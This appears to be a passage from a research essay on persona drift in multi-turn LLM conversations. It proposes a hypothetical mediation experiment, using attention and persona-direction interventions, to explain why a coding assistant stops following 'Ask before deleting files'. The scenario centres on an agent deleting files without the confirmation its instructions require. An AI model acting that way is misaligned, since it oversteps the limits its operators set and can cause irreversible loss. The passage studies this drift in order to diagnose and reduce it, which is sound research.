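The drift along the Assistant Axis showed a similar split between practical and open conversations, but open conversations don't all end with similar responses. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. When a model debated a copy of itself, its final responses had a style and content typical of that model across topics. The same happened when the researchers didn't assign the two copies opposing sides, so the debating roles weren't the cause.

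When two different models debated, each usually ended up between its own typical endpoint and its partner's. On a scale where 0 is a model's own endpoint and 1 is its partner's, GPT-4.1 nano moved to 0.67 on average and Claude Haiku only to 0.27. Claude Haiku tends to comment on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do so more as well. Fading alone can't explain the move toward the partner, just as it can't explain the self-chats where a chatbot adopted the other speaker's instruction. The move suggests imitation or an inference about the kind of conversation. Ko and Geiping had no comparison with practical tasks, so their study can't show whether such tasks would have prevented the move.

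Drift also doesn't have to keep growing. *Drift No More?* (2025) reports that it leveled off in both rewriting tasks and realistic conversations, and that reminders of the goal reduced it. All three explanations allow for both findings. Drift would level off once a diluted instruction had no influence left to lose, the model was certain of its role, or the agent copied its past behavior every time. A reminder would reduce drift by gaining attention, providing new evidence about the task, or interrupting the pattern.

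Observing a conversation can show how quickly behavior changes and where it settles, but not what would have happened after a different history of the same length. In the conversations with Lestat, the practical requests accumulated, the model's replies became more ordinary, and the character description got further away, all at the same time. To isolate the effect of the replies, a researcher would have to keep the requests and rewrite the replies in Lestat's voice without changing their length. If the model still drifted out of character, its ordinary replies couldn't be the main cause.

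A model's replies can be strongly correlated from one turn to the next even if the earlier reply doesn't influence the later one. *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model's behavior persisted from turn to turn. On one set of unsafe requests, three models refused on average 90% of the time after a refusal but only 33% of the time after an answer. However, Simhi and colleagues had arranged the requests so that each resembled the one before, and a model that couldn't see the earlier turns would also refuse in streaks if the most dangerous requests came close together. The correlation weakened when they shuffled the topics, but shuffling breaks up any such clusters as well as making the conversation less coherent. A fairer comparison would put the same question after a refusal and after an answer. The researcher should also write the earlier reply,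 because a conversation in which the model chose to refuse may already differ in other ways from one in which it answered.

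## A combined experiment that separates the two causes

A fuller test of the coding assistant would combine several of these methods in three stages. The researcher would first independently vary the prompt's length and the role it describes, then measure the model's attention to the instruction and its position along a persona direction. Finally, they would restore each measured quantity to its original value to see whether the assistant starts asking again. All results for the coding assistant below are hypothetical.

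### Stage one: crossing length with role

Each of the four prompts opens with "Ask before deleting files." A 300-token description of either a careful assistant or an autonomous release engineer follows. The two descriptions have the same format and mention deletion the same number of times. The long prompts then add 5,500 tokens of neutral filler. Every prompt ends with a request to clear out some old builds. The researcher runs the same set of tasks under all four prompts and records how often the model asks before deleting.

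| Description | Short prompt | Long prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Careful assistant | 95% | 85% |
| Autonomous engineer | 60% | 30% |

Lengthening the prompt lowers the rate by 10 points with the assistant's description and by 30 with the engineer's, so the main effect of length is their average, 20 points. The engineer's description lowers the rate by 35 points in the short prompt and by 55 in the long one, so its main effect is 45 points. The interaction is the difference between the two effects of length, 30 − 10 = 20 points.

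That interaction nearly disappears in log odds. Length lowers the log odds of asking by 1.21 with the assistant's description and by 1.25 with the engineer's. Bigelow and colleagues found that the effects of examples and steering also add up in log odds but not in probability. An interaction in percentage points is therefore weak evidence that length and role affect each other inside the model, and the researcher should compute the interaction on both scales.

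Yan and colleagues combined hints about a user's race and gender in a crossed design. Each mixed conversation contained two hints of each kind, and the comparison conversations had neutral details in place of one pair. In Llama-3-8B, changing the race hints from White to Black raised the share of race-stereotyped movies among the recommendations by 26 percentage points when the other hints suggested a woman, but by only 10 when they suggested a man. Across the models, the two kinds of hint together shifted the recommendations 28% to 38% less than the sum of their separate effects.

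Two more prompts would make the coding assistant's results easier to interpret. A long engineer prompt without the instruction would show how often the assistant asks when there is no instruction to dilute. Testing the company's original 6,000-token prompt would show whether a short description plus filler reproduces the problem. If the assistant asks 25% of the time with the original and 30% with the substitute, the substitute reproduces most of the drop from 95%.

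### Stage two: measuring both mediators

In every trial, the researcher records the model's persona position and the instruction's share of attention in the heads that normally attend to it, both at the last token before the response. Persona position runs from 0 for a typical careful assistant to 10 for a typical hurried engineer.

| Prompt | Attention share of the instruction | Persona position |
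|---|---|---|
| Short, assistant | 40% | 1 |
| Long, assistant | 22% | 2 |
| Short, engineer | 36% | 7 |
| Long, engineer | 18% | 8 |

The filler mostly lowers attention and the description mostly moves the persona position, but each slightly affects the other measure. The researcher can also use these measurements to check that the prompts worked as intended. If the filler had left the attention share at 40%, a steady rate of asking would not be evidence against dilution.

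Where the position is measured also matters, because an average over the whole prompt could miss a change in the character that replies. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) replayed a conversation in which Qwen3-32B came to describe itself as conscious. Capping the model's position while it wrote kept its replies close to the assistant but barely changed its position measured on the user's messages.

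Recording both mediators can't establish which of them matters. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compares five kinds of inserted message. A scrambled message drew the most attention but did not change the model's behavior. Only a conversational message written in the first person changed it, and that message drew less attention.

### Stage three: two rescues

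The researcher now tests two rescues on the long engineer prompt. The first raises the instruction's attention share from 18% to 40%, its level in the short assistant prompt. The second moves the persona position from 8 back to 1. Each rescue has a control that makes an equally large change elsewhere.

| Change to the long engineer prompt | Asks before deleting |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Restore attention to the instruction | 60% |
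| Move the same amount of attention to a random passage | 32% |
| Restore the persona position | 80% |
| Move equally far in a random direction | 33% |
| Restore both | 90% |

The two rescues raise the rate by 30 and 50 points separately but by only 60 together. Part of the shortfall arises because rates can't exceed 100%. In log odds, which have no upper limit, the separate gains are 1.25 and 2.23, and the joint gain is 3.04, still 0.44 less than the sum of the separate gains. The two rescues therefore seem to share part of their effect.

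Controls can change how a result is interpreted. In *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), patching in a matched activation reversed a model's average preference, raising its logit difference by 0.953. A random replacement raised it by 0.920, so nearly all of the effect came from disrupting the original activation. Without this control, the matched patch would have appeared to transfer specific information.

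Random noise can also be too weak a control. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) reports that a patch beat random noise of the same size by 3.67 on the outcome measure, but beat a patch at another position in the prompt by only 0.49. For the persona rescue, a useful second control is a shift of the same size between two characters unrelated to the task, such as a pirate and a librarian.

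Restoring attention head by head can also damage a model. Xiang fitted a separate boost to each head in Pythia-160m to stop the prompt's influence from fading, but the influence grew with distance instead, and perplexity rose by at least 140%. The researcher should therefore check that the coding assistant still completes ordinary tasks after its attention is restored, including tasks that involve no deletion.

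No published study appears to have run both rescues on a neglected instruction or a change of character. In the closest study, *Why Can't They Remember?*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested memory for sounds. They gave audio language models a spoken message with a background sound, such as rain, then asked about the sound after further conversation. Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy fell from 70% when the question came immediately to 56% in 16-turn conversations.

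Xiao and colleagues then tried to correct the model's failures in the 16-turn conversations. Boosting attention to the original message raised accuracy by 1.2 points from a baseline of 15%, the same gain as boosting attention to a random stretch of the conversation. In a separate test, they replaced the last token's activations at a late layer with those from a successful trial with the same sound. Accuracy rose from 13% to 75%, but only to 17% when the activations came from a trial with a different sound. They concluded that the model still had the information but in a form it couldn't use, and that misdirected attention was unlikely to be the main cause.

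The rescue may have succeeded by supplying the answer. Late activations from a trial that the model answered correctly probably contain that answer, while activations from a trial with another sound would favor a wrong one, so the control can't rule this out. The attention boost applied only to the last token, so it couldn't restore information that earlier tokens would have carried forward. For the coding assistant, the researcher can reduce the first problem by changing only the persona position and by extracting the persona direction from questions unrelated to deletion or permission.

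### Direct and indirect effects

The attention rescue might work by changing the role the model infers. The instruction is itself weak evidence of a careful assistant, and some of the attention it gains comes from the engineer's description.

In their second experiment, Beckmann and Butlin edited the stored activations that later tokens attend to, moving them toward the assistant persona, but only at the model's own earlier replies. Asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine" and the edited one always called itself a "language model". Beckmann and Butlin describe the results as preliminary, but the results suggest that a model infers its current character partly by attending to traces of its earlier one.

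The decisive step is to repeat the attention rescue while holding the persona position at its altered value:

1. The researcher runs the long engineer prompt unchanged and records the persona position at every layer, for every token after the instruction.
2. They run the same prompt again with attention to the instruction restored. At each layer, they move the persona position back to the value from the first run.
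3. They compare how often the assistant asks with the persona held and with it free to change.

If $v$ is the persona direction scaled to length 1, $h$ the activation and $p_0$ the recorded position, the correction in the second step is

$$h \leftarrow h + (p_0 - \langle h, v\rangle)\,v$$

Suppose restoring attention moves the position from 8 to 7, and the correction returns it to 8 by adding $v$ once. If the assistant then asks 50% of the time instead of 60%, part of the rescue depended on the persona.

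Causal mediation analysis defines these two parts precisely. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) describes how interpretability researchers use it to study the steps between a model's input and output. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), an early application to language models, gives the example of a drug that can affect patients directly, and also indirectly if taking it leads them to take aspirin.

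Let $Y(a, p)$ be how often the assistant asks when attention is $a$ and persona position is $p$. The altered values are $a_0$ and $p_0$, $a_1$ is the restored attention, and $p_1$ is the position the model reaches by itself once attention is restored.

$$\text{total} = Y(a_1, p_1) - Y(a_0, p_0) = 60 - 30 = 30 \text{ points}$$

$$\text{direct} = Y(a_1, p_0) - Y(a_0, p_0) = 50 - 30 = 20 \text{ points}$$

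$$\text{indirect} = Y(a_1, p_1) - Y(a_1, p_0) = 60 - 50 = 10 \text{ points}$$

Two thirds of the attention rescue therefore works without the persona, and the rest works by moving the persona position.

The indirect effect has a second version, $Y(a_0, p_1) - Y(a_0, p_0)$, which moves the persona position to 7 while leaving attention low. If the assistant then asks 38% of the time, this version is 8 points instead of 10. The other 2 points are an interaction, because the change in persona has a slightly larger effect when the model also attends to the instruction.

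Interactions can be much larger than this. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proved that patching clean activations in and patching them out measure different versions of the indirect effect. For one attention head in GPT-2, patching in gave an effect of 2.58 on the logit difference and patching out gave 0.29. The two methods ranked heads almost identically when the prompts differed by a single word, but they could disagree strongly when the prompts were less similar. A short prompt and a 6,000-token one are very different, so the researcher should report both versions of the effect.

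The persona rescue needs the same check in reverse. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, found that steering a head's queries can move attention away from tokens the model needs for reasoning and retrieval. When they removed the parts of the steering that moved attention, most of its intended effect disappeared. Because query steering acts only through attention, the researcher should steer the residual stream for this rescue instead, then repeat it with every head's attention held at its altered value. If the assistant still asks 78% of the time, compared with 80% before attention was held fixed, the persona rescue hardly depends on attention.

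### What the analysis assumes

In studies of people, mediation analysis assumes that no unmeasured factor influences any two of the treatment, the mediator and the outcome. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (2025) explains that measuring every such factor isn't always enough. If the treatment changes a second variable that affects both the mediator and the outcome, the data alone can't identify the natural direct and indirect effects. A researcher who studies a model has an advantage because they can set attention and persona directly and run the same prompt under both conditions, whereas no one can both give a patient a drug and withhold it.

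The persona direction also has to capture all of the role that matters, because any part outside it would count toward the direct effect. The direct effect includes every other consequence of restoring attention, such as a change in whether the model infers that someone is awake to answer questions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that the residual stream always carries information around whatever component a researcher patches. The 20 points are therefore the effect that doesn't pass through the measured persona position, which may include more than dilution of the instruction.

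The interventions also have to leave the model in a state it could reach naturally. Attention in one layer can affect the persona in the next, which can then affect attention in later layers, so the researcher has to hold the chosen variable fixed at every layer where it could change.

Comparing the probabilities of "Should" and "Deleting" as the first word of the response also avoids having to match tokens between runs. Once two runs have produced different text, their later tokens no longer correspond, so the first run can't supply a persona position for each token in the second. For longer responses, the researcher could estimate *interventional* effects, which use mediator values drawn at random from the altered trials instead of each trial's own value.

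### From results to conclusions

In the table, a rescue works if it clearly beats its controls.

| Stage one | Stage three | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Only length reduces asking | Restoring attention works even with the persona held; restoring the persona adds little | Context dilution |
| Only the engineer's description reduces asking | Restoring the persona works even with attention held; restoring attention adds little | Role inference |
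| Both reduce asking | Each rescue works with the other mediator held | Both causes |
| Length reduces asking | Restoring attention works only if the persona can change | Dilution changes the inferred role |
| The engineer's description reduces asking | Restoring the persona works only if attention can change | The inferred role lowers attention to the instruction |
| Either reduces asking | Neither rescue works | Neither measured mediator explains the change |
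| Both reduce asking | Restoring both gains far more or less than the separate gains combined, even in log odds | The effects don't add, so separate percentages for each cause would mislead |
| Neither reduces asking | No drop to rescue | These prompts don't reproduce the problem |

The hypothetical results fit the third row, with some of the fourth, since a third of the attention rescue depended on the persona.

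If neither rescue works, the cause could be imitation or an unfamiliar input length. But the researcher may also have chosen the wrong heads or persona direction, so the failure doesn't refute context dilution or role inference unless the same rescues work on prompts where the cause is known. To test the attention rescue, the researcher could use a short prompt and artificially lower the instruction's share of attention.

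Dilution would be a less likely explanation if filler lowered the attention share as much as the company's prompt does, but the assistant kept asking. It would also be less likely if the assistant asked less with the long engineer prompt than with the same prompt without the instruction.

Equal rates of asking would be evidence against role inference if the two descriptions had moved the model to very different persona positions. A drop in asking would also be evidence against it if every behavior the prompt doesn't mention, such as running optional tests, stayed the same. This second result is weaker because a narrow inference about deletions could also produce such a narrow change.

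### Choosing outcomes and sample size in advance

The researcher should choose the heads, the persona direction and the strength of each rescue on separate prompts, then fix them before the main experiment. The main outcome could be whether the assistant asks before deleting. Skipped optional tests could be a second outcome, to show how far the change spreads. Limiting the number of comparisons also helps. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* specifies 72 comparisons between a patch and its controls in advance, and the confidence interval favored the patch in 70 of them.

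To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs about

$$n = \frac{7.85\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

independent trials. Distinguishing 60% from 50%, the two results of the attention rescue, takes about 385 trials per condition. The 20-point interaction in stage one needs about 123 trials per prompt, while a main effect of 20 points needs only about 31. An interaction takes four times as many because it compares two differences instead of averaging them.

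Using the same deletion tasks in every condition can reduce the number of trials needed. Yan and colleagues used 50 matched pairs of conversations per condition and measured outcomes in more detail than yes or no. With 50 independent yes-or-no trials per condition and rates near 50%, an experiment would reliably detect only differences of about 28 percentage points or more.

Repeated samples from one prompt aren't independent tests of an explanation. The researcher needs many deletion tasks and several versions of each description and filler, and should include the variation between them when calculating uncertainty. Before calling an effect absent, the researcher also needs to have chosen, in advance, the largest change that would still count as no effect. To show that a control changes a rate near 30% by less than 5 percentage points in either direction, each condition would need at least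 650 independent trials.

### What closed models allow

Users of a closed model can't see its attention or activations, but they can still run stage one. That stage can show whether length or content matters, but not whether attention or an inferred role mediates the change.

Experimenters can replace the rescues with short messages just before the request. One message repeats "Ask before deleting files", another says the assistant is careful, and a third of equal length is neutral. These are only rough substitutes, because a repeated instruction is also evidence about the role, and a role statement also takes attention from other text.

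*Prompting Against Persona Drift* compares such messages in 1,200 conversations, half of them with the closed models GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The models played students with ADHD, and the outcome was how far their symptoms drifted over 28 turns. Resending the whole persona reduced drift by 35% to 38%. A two-sentence reminder to follow the persona reduced drift by 22% to 27%, although it restated none of the persona's traits. Instructions that another model wrote to correct specific behaviors reduced drift by 87%.

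The reminder, like the trading agents' daily mandates, could have worked through attention or as evidence about the role. The specific instructions gave the model new information about what to change, which could reduce the drift regardless of its cause. The experiment had no neutral message of equal length, so we can't tell how much of each benefit came from the interruption alone.

Running all three stages on an open model first would provide a hypothesis about a closed one. If both models then produced similar rates under the four prompts, the hypothesis would become more plausible but remain unconfirmed, because different combinations of attention and persona can produce the same four rates.
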